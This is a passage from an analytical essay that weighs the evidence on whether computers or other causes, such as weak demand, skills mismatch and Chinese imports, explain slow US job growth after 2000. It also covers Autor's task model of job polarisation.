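sales jobs = sales workers per $1 million of GDP × GDP in millions of dollars

Since 2.08 ÷ 1.79 is 1.16, the number of sales jobs would have fallen only if output had grown by less than 16% over the seven years. At Bernstein's growth rates, five years at 3.3% (the average for 1989–2000) and two years at 2.4% give output growth of about 23%, so the number of sales jobs rose by about 6%.

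For comparison, Bernstein puts productivity growth across the whole economy at 1.8% a year in the first period and 2.1% in the second. By the same method, these rates imply that the economy needed about 12% fewer hours for each dollar of output by 2002.

| 1995 = 100 | 2002 (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | 123 |
| Sales workers per $1 million of GDP | 86 |
| Number of sales workers | 106 |
| Hours of all work per $1 million of GDP | 88 |
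| Hours of all work | 108 |

These estimates come from average growth rates and compare the number of sales workers with the hours of all work, but the two falls, 14% and 12%, are close. When productivity rises, a million dollars of output takes less labour, and sales work was nearly typical in this respect. The statistic is good evidence that sales staff became more productive, but not that machines were driving people out of selling.

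The series also stops in 2002, the last year with consistent data, so it misses most of the decade Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted to explain. Online shopping was too small to have caused the fall, although Kling summed up the figures as "Good-bye, sales clerk. Hello, one-click ordering." Rieley (2020), in *Inside the decline of sales occupations*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, gives online shopping's share of retail sales as 3.6% in 2008, six years after the series ends. The share reached 9.9% in 2018, when there were still 15.7 million sales jobs. Rieley expected almost no change in that total over the following ten years, with telemarketers losing a sixth of their jobs and insurance agents gaining a tenth.

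Brynjolfsson and McAfee added that nearly one in 12 sales workers lost their jobs in the recession, and took this as a sign that the trend was accelerating. They may have been right, but shops also need fewer staff when customers spend less, so the recession could have caused the same losses even without kiosks.

Other cases in the book have a similar weakness. Hotels and airports replaced clerks with kiosks, speech-recognition systems replaced telephone operators, and Amazon needed fewer shop assistants than ordinary retailers. Each case shows that a machine can do a particular job, but not how many people found work elsewhere because of it.

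MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) gives an example that points the other way. A warehouse with robots from Kiva Systems, a company Amazon had bought, could handle up to four times as many orders as one without them. Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, doubted that the robots had put many people out of work, because some of his customers were growing too fast to hire enough staff. He had previously worked at Webvan, an online grocer that spent $120 to ship a $100 order and went out of business. Mountz sold robots, so he had every reason to play down job losses, but the Webvan figures do show how a company with too little automation can lose all its jobs.

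### The great decoupling chart

The most influential evidence was a chart of productivity and employment. Bernstein had plotted a version of it a few years before his 2014 article, and he called the gap between the lines the "jaws of the snake". He measured employment in full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs counted as one full-time job. Brynjolfsson and McAfee later centred their argument about the great decoupling on the chart.

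The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines*, a critique by a Californian think tank, reconstructed their version from Bureau of Labor Statistics data. One line is output per hour in businesses outside farming and the other is the number of private-sector jobs. Dollars per hour and millions of jobs do not fit on one scale, so the chart converts both into an index:

index in a given year = 100 × (value in that year ÷ value in 1947)

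The productivity and employment lines both start at 100 in 1947. If private employers had 40 million workers in 1947 and 100 million in a later year, the employment line would stand at 250 in the later year. For decades the two lines rose almost together. Around 2000 the employment line flattened while productivity kept climbing.

An indexed chart shows how much each quantity has grown since the starting year, not how many jobs there should be. If productivity stands at 400 and employment at 250, the gap of 150 is not a count of missing jobs. The gap can also widen without any change in either growth rate. If productivity grows by 2.5% a year and employment by 1.5%, the lines stand at 164 and 135 after 20 years, and at 440 and 244 after 60.

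The Breakthrough Institute made a related objection, that the gap had been open for more than 30 years. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap, but the employment line would be flat after 2000 whatever year the chart started. That flat line shows the same decade without new jobs already described, so the chart adds nothing new that needs explaining.

Bernstein gave a similar reason to Miller and Atkinson's for expecting productivity and employment to move together: higher productivity makes goods cheaper, and the extra demand creates work. On this view, productivity and employment separated because demand was weak. Mishel argued the same from the growth figures.

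The Breakthrough Institute also replaced labour productivity with **total factor productivity**, whose growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital (machines, buildings and software). If labour and capital both grow by 2% and output by 3%, total factor productivity has grown by 1%. In the revised chart, employment and total factor productivity grew at the same rate for about three decades after 1947, and then employment grew faster.

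This rebuttal goes too far. A firm that buys robots and dismisses half its staff has raised its capital per worker, and total factor productivity leaves out that kind of gain. It measures innovation better than labour productivity does, but it can miss much of the substitution that worried Brynjolfsson and McAfee. The critique is more convincing on the recession itself. It cites John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, who explains that output per hour held up because the cut in hours left more equipment for each remaining hour, and because employers mostly dismissed less-skilled workers, which raised the average skill of those who stayed.

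*A Wicked Flip?*, a set of slides by McAfee, adds real GDP per head and median family income to the chart, which runs from 1947 to 2012. The added lines make a better case that ordinary Americans had stopped sharing in growth. They do little to support the claim that technology was the cause, especially since Brynjolfsson acknowledged to Bernstein and Raman that productivity growth had slowed by the mid-2000s. Mishel, at the Economic Policy Institute, called the link between digitisation and slow job growth Brynjolfsson and McAfee's weakest case, because their only evidence for it was that the lines had separated.

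### How reviewers and economists responded

The first reviewers were mostly impressed. The Los Angeles Times called the argument compelling and used it to criticise states for crowding classrooms and raising the cost of college. The Financial Times's reviewer found Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case powerful but thought they had neglected globalisation, above all China's arrival in the world economy. He or she also considered it "only arguable" that technological change had sped up. Lohr reported that the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen disputed the acceleration too.

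The review of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book in Stanford Social Innovation Review tried to reconcile them with Cowen. It suggested that they were looking at the technology sector, where innovation was fast, while Cowen was looking at the whole economy, including health care, education and government, where it was slow. On this account, companies with few new products to invest in would use computers to cut costs. The idea is attractive, but the review gave no figures to support it.

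Labour economists were harder to persuade. Peter Diamond, who had won a Nobel Prize in 2010 partly for work on unemployment, told MIT Technology Review in 2011 that he did not expect technology to cause permanently high unemployment, though he thought the jobs at risk were now higher up the income scale. In the magazine's 2013 article, Richard Freeman of Harvard said that "no one really knows" why job growth had been so poor, because the effects of technology are very hard to separate from other influences on the economy. He also doubted that technology could change so many industries quickly enough to explain the recent job numbers.

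David Autor's doubts carried weight because he had spent years studying how computers change work, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on his research. He agreed that employment had sagged after 2000 and that "something did change", but saw little evidence linking the change to computers. He was not sure that productivity had grown strongly, and if it had not, the poor job growth might reflect a sluggish economy. He believed that computers had polarised jobs, but said this was very different from reducing their total number.

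In a December 2012 article, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the great decoupling "is not going to reverse course", because digital technology would not stop advancing. Six months later, Brynjolfsson sounded much less sure, telling MIT Technology Review that he was not ready to conclude that economic progress and employment had separated for good.

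## The rival explanations: weak demand and Chinese imports

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots for Slow Job Growth In 2000s*, Lawrence Mishel attributed the great decoupling to weak demand rather than computers. He argued that the American economy of the 2000s grew too slowly to need many more workers because two bubbles collapsed, first in technology shares and then in housing, and the government did too little to replace the lost spending.

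### Mishel's accounting

Mishel started from the familiar rule that growth in hours equals growth in output minus growth in productivity. The rule follows from an identity, an equation that is true by definition. Output (Q) equals output per hour (Q/L) multiplied by hours worked (L):

Q = (Q/L) × L

Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours and produce $50 worth of goods an hour, or $50,000 in all. Better machines then raise output per hour by 2%, to $51. If customers buy 2% more, the firm still needs 1,000 hours. If they buy 3.5% more, it needs about 1,015 hours, and if they buy only 1% more, it needs about 990. The machines are the same in all three cases, so whether the firm hires or lays off workers depends on how much its sales grow.

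In Mishel's figures, hours worked in the United States grew by 1.7% a year in the 1980s, 1.5% in the 1990s and only 0.3% from 2000 to 2007. Bernstein's growth rates for output and productivity are consistent with the last two figures.

| Growth per year | Output | Productivity | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Late 1990s only | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

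Growth in hours fell by 1.2 percentage points between the 1990s and the 2000s. Slower output growth accounts for 0.9 points and faster productivity growth for 0.3, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee's explanation could account for at most a quarter of the slowdown. Measured against the late 1990s, it could account for none, because productivity growth had slowed too. The late 1990s are Mishel's best evidence. If fast productivity growth destroyed jobs, jobs should have been scarce then, but hours grew faster than in any other period he examined.

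Mishel added that productivity grew slowly from 2007 to 2012, which helped employment, and that the stock of business capital, including software, grew about half as fast in the 2000s as in the two previous decades. He also pointed out that hours had stopped growing before, in the recessions of the mid-1970s, early 1980s and early 1990s.

However, Mishel's formula is an identity, so it would also hold if Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right. In the mechanism they proposed, software moves income from people who spend it to people who save it, which reduces sales. The formula would correctly show slow output growth, but software would have caused it. Mishel needs evidence from outside the formula to attribute the slow growth to the bubbles.

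The timing supports the weak-demand explanation, since output slowed when the technology bubble burst. But the unemployment rate had fallen to 4.4% by May 2007, and a seven-year shortage of spending should have left more people looking for work. Some of the slow growth in hours worked must have come from people who had stopped looking.

Mishel also conceded that it matters which industries become more productive. Suppose machines make both televisions and bread 10% cheaper. If people respond by buying 20% more televisions and 2% more bread, television makers hire and bakeries cut staff. Technology could reduce employment if it mainly raised productivity in industries like baking, but Mishel thought it implausible that this explained a slowdown of this size.

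### Did the unemployed have the wrong skills?

If workers had the wrong skills, employers should have had vacancies they could not fill, and there was some evidence that they did. From late 2009, job openings rose while unemployment barely moved. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Sahin, Song and colleagues, 2012) cites research showing that the same level of vacancies would previously have meant an unemployment rate two to three percentage points lower. *The Great Recession and its Aftermath* (Rothstein, 2015) quotes a 2010 speech by Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis: "Firms have jobs, but can’t find appropriate workers."

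Economists speak of **mismatch** when vacancies are in different industries, occupations or places from the unemployed. Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, doubted that mismatch had caused the slump. Unemployment rose by more than five and a half percentage points in little over two years, and industries rarely change that fast. People had also talked of permanently higher unemployment in the early 1980s, when the rate reached 10.8%, but they stopped when it fell.

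Lazear and Spletzer first checked whether the labour force had shifted towards groups with high unemployment. Suppose construction employs 10% of workers and has 10% unemployment, and all other workers have 5%. The national rate is 5.5%. If construction grows to 20% of the workforce and nothing else changes, the national rate rises to 6%, entirely because the composition of the workforce changed. If both groups' rates double instead, the national rate rises to 11%, and none of the increase comes from composition.

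Almost all of the actual rise was of the second kind. Construction had 8.4% of the workforce in 2007 and accounted for 19.4% of the rise in unemployment, but it also accounted for 21.5% of the decline up to March 2012. Long-run changes in the composition of the workforce had been lowering unemployment, because older and better-educated workers lose their jobs less often. Lazear and Spletzer estimate that ageing alone had reduced the rate by 0.8 points since 1982.

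A rise in unemployment within every industry is good evidence against the idea that workers were stuck in dying industries, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee made a different claim. If computers replace clerks in banks, hospitals and factories, unemployment rises in all of those industries, just as it does when customers everywhere stop spending.

A better test uses vacancies. Lazear and Spletzer call an economy balanced if every industry has the same number of unemployed people per vacancy. They write λ for the national ratio, and Uᵢ and Vᵢ for the unemployed and the vacancies in industry *i*. Their index is the share of all the unemployed (U) who would have to change industry to restore the balance:

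M = Σ |Uᵢ − λVᵢ| ÷ 2U

Suppose construction has 300 unemployed workers and 50 vacancies, and health care has 100 unemployed workers and 150 vacancies. Nationally there are 400 unemployed people for 200 vacancies, so λ is 2. In a balanced economy, construction would have 100 unemployed workers and health care 300. Each industry is 200 away from its balanced number. M is the total gap of 400 divided by twice total unemployment, or 0.5, which means half the unemployed are in the wrong industry. If unemployment then doubles in both industries, M stays at 0.5, so a general slump does not register as mismatch.

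The index of mismatch between industries rose from 0.144 in January 2007 to 0.320 in April 2009. By late 2011 it was back at its pre-recession level, although almost twice as many people were unemployed as in 2007. Lazear and Spletzer also compared occupations, which bears more directly on the claim about clerks. According to *The U.S. Labor Market* (2013), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their study, mismatch between occupations was always higher than mismatch between industries but had fallen below its pre-recession level. Retraining builders as nurses would not have helped much, because health care also had more unemployed workers than vacancies.

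Sahin and colleagues objected that this index counts misplaced jobseekers but doesn't measure how much unemployment their misplacement causes. A builder who moves into health care reduces unemployment only if he is more likely to be hired there. They therefore compared the actual distribution of jobseekers across sectors with the one a planner would choose if people could be moved freely, and calculated how many hires the economy lost because of the difference.

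Sahin and colleagues concluded that mismatch explained at most a third of the 5.4-point rise in unemployment from its 2006 average. Mismatch between industries explained about 0.75 points, and mismatch between detailed occupations just over 1.5. Mismatch between places had no measurable effect, although many people had expected homeowners to be stuck in towns where prices had collapsed. The researchers regarded even a third as generous, because in reality people cannot switch occupations freely. Mismatch had also begun to decline in 2010.

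In their breakdown by education, mismatch contributed most to unemployment among college graduates and least among people who had not finished high school. This is hard to reconcile with the view that mismatch is a problem of unskilled workers in a digital economy.

Rothstein looked at wages instead, since employers who can't find the workers they need should offer more money. He found little sign of this before 2015 in any sizeable labour market. The clearest exception was mining and logging, where the North Dakota oil boom produced shortages, but that sector had only about 0.5% of American jobs. In the information industry, the subject of many stories about shortages, employers had by then restored only a third of the jobs they had cut.

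He also attributed the extra vacancies to employers being choosy and offering low pay. A manager with a hundred applicants can advertise a low wage, add requirements and interview for months while the job still counts as open. Workers seemed to know that jobs were scarce, since they were still quitting much less often than in 2006. Rothstein (2012), in *The Labor Market Four Years into the Crisis*, had already concluded that the main problem was a shortfall in the total demand for labour.

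Demand for labour can fall because customers spend less or because machines can do more of the work. Either way there are few vacancies anywhere, and wages stay low. Lazear and Spletzer acknowledge that a structural problem can exist without mismatch, if every industry permanently has many unemployed people for each vacancy. Their results and Rothstein's are therefore strong evidence against the skills shortage Kocherlakota described, but much weaker evidence against Brynjolfsson and McAfee's more radical claim that the economy might not need all its workers.

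### Chinese imports

The Financial Times's reviewer complained that Brynjolfsson and McAfee neglected China. Between 1990 and 2011 China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 2% to 16%, helped by market reforms and by its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. American manufacturing employment held at about 17 million through the 1990s, then fell to 13.9 million by 2007 and 11.4 million by 2011.

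Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated how much of the damage came from China. They compared 392 manufacturing industries and measured how exposed each one was:

exposure = increase in imports from China ÷ (US shipments + imports − exports)

The quantity in brackets is the size of the American market for the product in 1991. If American luggage makers ship $9 billion of goods and export $1 billion of them, while shops import $2 billion, the market is $10 billion. Another $1 billion of Chinese suitcases raises the industry's exposure by ten percentage points. On average, each extra percentage point of exposure reduced an industry's employment by 1.3%.

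A simple comparison would have given only 0.8%. When Americans want more sofas, both imports and American furniture jobs increase, so imports look less harmful than they are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used only the part of import growth that matched China's growing sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, because American tastes can't explain that growth. The method would fail if tastes changed in the same way in all these countries at once.

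They then widened the estimate to include manufacturers' suppliers. A steel mill that closes stops buying iron ore, for example, and the industry that mines it sells 83% of its output to manufacturers. Finally, they compared 722 commuting zones, clusters of counties within which most people both live and work, to see whether other local employers hired the people whom factories had laid off.

| What the estimate covers | Jobs lost to Chinese imports, 1999–2011 |
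|---|---|
| Factories that compete with Chinese goods | 560,000 |
| Those factories and their suppliers, manufacturing only | 985,000 |
| Those factories and their suppliers, all industries | 1.98 million |
| Whole local economies | 2.37 million |

The last figure is the largest because other local employers did not replace the lost jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues found almost no growth in the industries that were not exposed to Chinese imports, although economists would normally expect some industries to grow as others shrink. They attribute this to laid-off workers spending less in local shops and restaurants, which cancelled out any new hiring.

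These estimates are probably the best available evidence for a non-technological cause, but the headline figure of two million makes them look more solid than they are. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared only industries within the same broad sector, such as one kind of textile firm with another, the direct effect shrank by about 40%, which they suspected was partly due to errors in measuring exposure. They also left out jobs created by exports to China, because growth in China's sales to other rich countries is a poor measure of how much China bought from America. They found it somewhat reassuring that American imports from China were about five times as large as exports to it.

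Acemoglu and colleagues call the local estimate a lower bound, which seems too confident. A comparison between places shows how much worse exposed towns did than sheltered ones, but it misses any gain that reached every town equally. For example, cheaper Chinese toys leave all American families with more money for other things. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that industries may have expanded in other towns as exposed ones declined.

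Taken at face value, the 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs lost to Chinese imports are about an eighth of the 18 million that Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted as missing. Most of the losses came before the recession, when roughly six million jobs were missing, and imports would account for more than a third of those. Imports do not explain the slow recovery well, because the growth in exposure to them fell from 0.8 points a year in 1999–2007 to 0.3 in the next four years.

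### Trade and computers side by side

Imports and computers both threaten routine work, so a study of only one may attribute the other's effects to it. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, measured both in the same 722 commuting zones. For trade, they calculated the growth in Chinese imports per local worker. Between 2000 and 2007, it was $3,490 around Providence, Rhode Island, an old manufacturing centre, and $490 around New Orleans, which made few of the things China sold.

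To measure exposure to computers, they scored occupations by how much of the work was routine rather than physical or analytical, and labelled the top third as routine. A place's exposure is the share of its workers in those occupations. Employment in the 1990s might already reflect the arrival of computers, so they predicted each place's share from its industries in 1950.

A place's exposure to computerization was almost unrelated to its exposure to Chinese imports. Routine jobs were common around the Great Lakes and in office cities such as New York and Dallas. Imports affected towns that made furniture, toys and clothes, many of them in states such as Tennessee and Mississippi. Because the two kinds of exposure overlapped so little, it is possible to estimate their effects separately.

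Every extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the employment-to-population ratio by 0.83 percentage points over ten years. Most of the people affected left the labour force, so they were not counted as unemployed. Production workers held about half of the factory jobs lost, and managers, engineers and office staff held most of the rest.

Places with many routine jobs also lost routine jobs, but other work grew, and Autor and colleagues found no significant fall in total employment. They concluded that trade reduced the number of jobs while computers changed the kinds of jobs. Men who lost routine work tended to find managerial, professional or technical work instead. Women did not, and their employment was an exception to the overall result. Over a decade, their employment rate fell 1.8 percentage points more in a place with many routine jobs (the 75th percentile) than in one with few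 (the 25th).

For the whole population, the lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that computers did not reduce employment. When Autor and colleagues estimated both effects together, each additional percentage point of routine employment was associated with a fall of 0.21 points in the employment ratio, with a standard error of 0.25. This implies a gap between the same two kinds of place of about 0.8 points per decade, compared with about 0.9 for trade. The effects are similar in size, but the trade estimate is precise enough to give confidence that Chinese imports reduced employment in these towns, while the true effect of computers could easily be zero.

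### What the housing boom hid

Imports help resolve a problem in Mishel's account, which is that unemployment was only 4.4% in 2007 even though factories were shedding millions of workers. Lazear and Spletzer discuss an answer from the economists Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, who argued in 2012 that the construction boom had hidden the unemployment that the decline of manufacturing would otherwise have caused. Someone who lost a job in a furniture factory could find work building houses until the housing bubble burst, when both kinds of work were scarce.

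Lazear and Spletzer accept this but think it explains little of the rise in unemployment, because construction's share of the labour force grew only slightly in the mid-2000s. Their figures suggest that some builders had to find another trade. Between October 2009 and March 2012, construction lost another 480,000 jobs, yet the number of unemployed construction workers fell by 787,000, so those workers must have found jobs elsewhere or given up looking.

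The masking argument resembles Kling's view that the housing boom had hidden the damage done by computers. But the boom hid the decline of factory work, and the evidence on that decline points more to China than to computers. Autor and colleagues found that computers had removed production jobs in manufacturing in the 1980s and 1990s, but had no such effect between 2000 and 2007.

### What Brynjolfsson and McAfee can still reply

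Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves called sluggish demand "in large part to blame" for the lack of jobs, so showing that it was the largest cause does not refute them. The studies of mismatch do not rule out their argument either, since the 1.5 percentage points of unemployment that Sahin and colleagues attributed to mismatched occupations amount to more than two million people.

Defenders of the technology explanation can also point out that Chinese imports account for only part of the loss of factory jobs. U.S. manufacturing lost 5.8 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 985,000 of them, about a sixth, to Chinese competition. The recession accounts for many of the others, but probably not for all. MIT Technology Review reported in 2013 that China itself had fewer factory workers than in 1997, which would be strange if the jobs had simply moved there.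 But China was cutting staff at overstaffed state factories in the late 1990s, so automation need not be the main reason for that decline.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's best reply comes from the later years covered by *Untangling Trade and Technology*. By the 2000s computers were mostly replacing people who process information outside manufacturing, such as office clerks, as they had described. Adding up the separate estimates for these industries shows how the balance changed. Each figure is the change per decade in the percentage of working-age adults in that kind of job, for every extra percentage point of local workers in routine occupations.

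| Jobs outside manufacturing | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Managerial, professional and technical | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Other, mostly manual | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Total | +0.25 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

In the 1980s, new jobs far outnumbered lost ones. After 2000, new jobs replaced only about half of those lost. The gains in the last column are too imprecise to rule out either zero or full replacement, so the figures suggest but don't prove that computers had begun to reduce employment. They are still more direct evidence for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's thesis than anything in the book.

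Brynjolfsson and McAfee could add that comparing towns misses some of software's effect on jobs. A travel website can take customers from travel agents in every town at once, so no town looks worse than another. That may well be true, but they would be relying on national totals again, and they would still have to explain why jobs were so plentiful in the late 1990s, when productivity was growing faster.

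## The view that computers changed the mix of jobs, not the number

Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who has studied more than a century of change in technology and schooling, shares Autor's view that computers polarised jobs without reducing their total number. Katz told MIT Technology Review in 2013 that over the long run people had never run out of work, because they kept inventing new things to do.

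Most prominent economists seem to have agreed. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) reports a February 2014 poll of a panel of leading American academics, to which Autor belongs. In the poll, 88% agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43% also agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason median pay had stagnated over the previous decade, and only 28% disagreed. Autor called these results stunning. His explanation of how machines can lower pay without reducing the number of jobs starts with what computers can do.

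### The task model

Economists had known since the 1990s that industries which bought computers also hired more graduates, and they called this skill-biased technological change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that the phrase names the pattern without explaining it. They proposed treating a job as a bundle of tasks and asking which tasks a machine could perform. Levy and Murnane also wrote the 2004 book that Brynjolfsson and McAfee contrasted with their own argument.

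Their first example of a computer is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. An ordinary computer program is far faster but has the same limit. It does only what somebody has spelled out beforehand, and for many tasks nobody can write down the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell", and Autor calls the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox. Programs that learn rules from examples have since loosened this limit, but they played little part in the decades these studies cover.

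Ordinary programs cannot do two very different kinds of task: abstract tasks, which require judgement, persuasion or expert knowledge, and manual service tasks, which require dexterity and common sense. In one of Autor's examples, a hotel cleaner has to recognise that a soda can on the floor is rubbish and that a perfume bottle beside it probably fell there.

| Kind of task | Examples | Effect of cheaper computing |
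|---|---|---|
| Routine | Adding columns of figures, repeating one movement on an assembly line | Computers replace the worker |
| Abstract | Managing a team, forming a hypothesis, arguing a legal case | The worker gets more done |
| Manual service | Cleaning rooms, waiting at tables, helping an elderly person dress | Little direct effect |

Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote the first two rows as an equation:

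Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, and C is computing, measured by the amount of routine labour it can replace. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. The plus sign means that computers and routine workers are interchangeable. The multiplication sign means that production requires both routine and non-routine work, and that more of one makes the other more productive.

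In this model, when the price of computing falls, the wage for routine work falls by the same proportion, because no employer will pay more for routine work than a computer costs. Firms then use more routine work, which makes non-routine workers more productive and raises their pay. Some routine workers move to non-routine jobs as a result, so computers supply all of the extra routine work and also replace the workers who left.

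Suppose β is one half, and an hour of routine work pays $20 while an hour of abstract work pays $30. If the price of computing halves, the routine wage drops to $10 and the abstract wage doubles to $60, so the ratio of abstract to routine wages rises from 1.5 to 6. Actual wages have never moved like that, because computers are not perfect substitutes for clerks, but wages move in the same direction under milder assumptions.

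The equation leaves out manual service work, so the prediction that low-paid jobs will grow needs a separate argument. It also assumes that every worker always supplies the same amount of labour, so nobody in the model can be unemployed or give up looking for work. The mix of jobs can change, but the number is fixed by assumption. That assumption was reasonable for a paper about skills, but it means that Autor, Levy and Murnane's model is no evidence against Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim that some displaced workers would stop working.

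### A bookkeeper's job

A wholesale firm in the 1970s might have employed five bookkeepers. Each would spend 30 hours a week copying invoices into ledgers, adding columns and checking that the totals agreed, and the other ten on questions such as why a supplier had billed twice, or whether to warn the owner about a customer who paid later every month.

Accounting software takes over the first part, leaving 50 of the 200 hours of work, little more than one job. The remaining bookkeeper is more useful than before because she can answer the owner's question from up-to-date figures. If the owner now wants weekly accounts instead of the quarterly ones he used to accept, there may be enough work for two.

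The others can't go on selling their old skill. Autor (2022) points out in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* that no employer today would pay someone to add columns of numbers. They could move up to become accountants or financial analysts, whom the same software has made more productive. But professional jobs often require degrees that take five to ten years to earn, so few people can enter quickly, and those already there keep most of the gain. Or they could move down to a job in a restaurant or a care home, where almost anyone can start after a little training. The newcomers then hold down the pay of the people who already worked there.

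In Autor's account, how a group of workers fares depends on three things: whether computers help with their main tasks or take them over, whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper, and how easily other people can enter the occupation. Analysts did well on all three. Cleaners gained little from computers directly and faced plenty of competition for their jobs.

In the nineteenth century, new machines and larger firms created so much information to process that the number of clerks rose rapidly. Computers also create more information, but they can process it too, so they have had the opposite effect on clerks.

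If all the displaced bookkeepers find other work, the mix of jobs changes but the number stays the same. If one retires early because a café job isn't worth having, the economy has one job fewer. The theory allows for both outcomes, so deciding between them requires evidence.

### The evidence that jobs polarised

Autor, Levy and Murnane measured tasks using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook. Its examiners had visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics, such as finger dexterity. The researchers combined these scores with census data on who worked where, and scaled each kind of task so that the average job in 1960 scored 50.

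Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual work fell by 4.3. The average rose by 6.8 points for analytical work and by 11.5 for interactive work, such as directing other people. Both kinds of routine work had been increasing in the 1960s, before most employers had computers.

They also tested whether an industry's task mix in 1960 predicted its later computer use. Among 140 industries, those whose work was more routine in 1960 used more computers in 1997. An industry with a routine share ten percentage points higher ranked about 19 places higher out of 100 in computer use. This is a good test because industries in 1960 were not organised in anticipation of the personal computer. But routine work in 1960 accounts for only a tenth of the differences among industries in later computer use.

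However, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that non-routine manual work declined in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. Their data showed a general move towards more skilled work. The evidence of growth in low-paid jobs came from other researchers, starting with Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, who coined the term "job polarisation" in a 2003 working paper.

Autor sorts all US non-farm work into ten groups and counts four as middle-skill: sales; office and administrative work; production and repair; and operators and labourers. Their share of employment fell from 60% in 1979 to 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. Professional, technical and managerial jobs grew, as did low-paid service jobs such as cooking, cleaning and caring.

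In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), Autor and David Dorn tried to show that computers had caused the growth in low-skill service jobs. They compared 722 commuting zones, using a measure of routine work that they used again in *Untangling Trade and Technology*. Places that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster and moved more of their less-educated workers into service occupations. Pay in those places rose most at the top and the bottom. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, quote Autor and Dorn's national figures. Among workers without a college education, the share of hours in service occupations rose by more than half between 1980 and 2005, and real hourly pay in those occupations rose by about 12%. Autor and Dorn argued that computers made goods cheaper, while people with more money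 to spend still wanted meals, haircuts and clean houses, which machines could not supply.

Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons divided occupations in 16 Western European countries into three groups by pay and tracked them from 1993 to 2010. According to the figures Autor reproduces from their 2014 paper, the middle group's share of employment fell in every country, by between 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland. The low-paid group's share rose in 14 of the 16. The United States is roughly in the middle of the range. Since these countries have very different unions, minimum wages and schools, a shared cause is likely, but they shared cheap Chinese imports as well as computers. Goos, Manning and Salomons therefore fitted a model that included both automation and offshoring (moving work abroad), and found that automation mattered more.

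The "middle" also covers slightly different jobs in the European study and in Autor's American data. The European study counts shop salespeople as low-paid and drivers and building workers as middle-paid, while sales is one of the four middle groups in Autor's data.

### Sixty years of shrinking

Mishel, who had used an accounting exercise to attribute the missing jobs to weak demand, also criticised the polarisation research. *Don’t Blame the Robots*, which he wrote with Shierholz and Schmitt for the Economic Policy Institute in 2013, is about wages, not the number of jobs. They examined whether changes in occupations could explain why American pay had become so unequal since 1979. They traced the three groups back to 1959, using data that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Autor had assembled.

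| Share of US employment (%) | 1959 | 1969 | 1979 | 1989 | 1999 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid occupations | 20.9 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 29.3 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| Middle-paid occupations | 65.7 | 63.5 | 60.6 | 56.2 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| – office and administrative staff | 16.0 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| – operators, fabricators and labourers | 26.2 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
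| Low-paid service occupations | 13.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 18.0 |

Schmitt (2013), in a short summary of the argument, noted that jobs in the middle of the range were already losing share in the 1950s and 1960s, when pay grew quickly for nearly everyone. Pay became much more unequal after 1979, but the trend in occupations continued much as before, so it does not explain the sudden change in pay well.

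This objection is strong against the polarisation theory of wages but weaker against the claim that computers changed the mix of jobs, as the two middle groups in the table show. Operators and labourers were losing share in the 1960s, when few factories had computers, so something older than computing was reducing their share. Office staff gained 2.6 points in the 1960s and have lost share ever since. That turning point fits the 2003 study, in which routine mental work rose until about 1970 and then fell.

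The same figures limit how much computers can explain. Between 1979 and 2007 the middle-paid share fell by 12.6 points, of which operators and labourers account for 7.7. Office staff, whom software most clearly displaced, account for 3.5. Sales workers, whom Brynjolfsson and McAfee described being replaced by kiosks, held a larger share in 2007 than in 1979. Most of the decline was therefore in manual work, where ordinary machinery and imports are serious alternative explanations.

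### Was there any polarisation after 2000?

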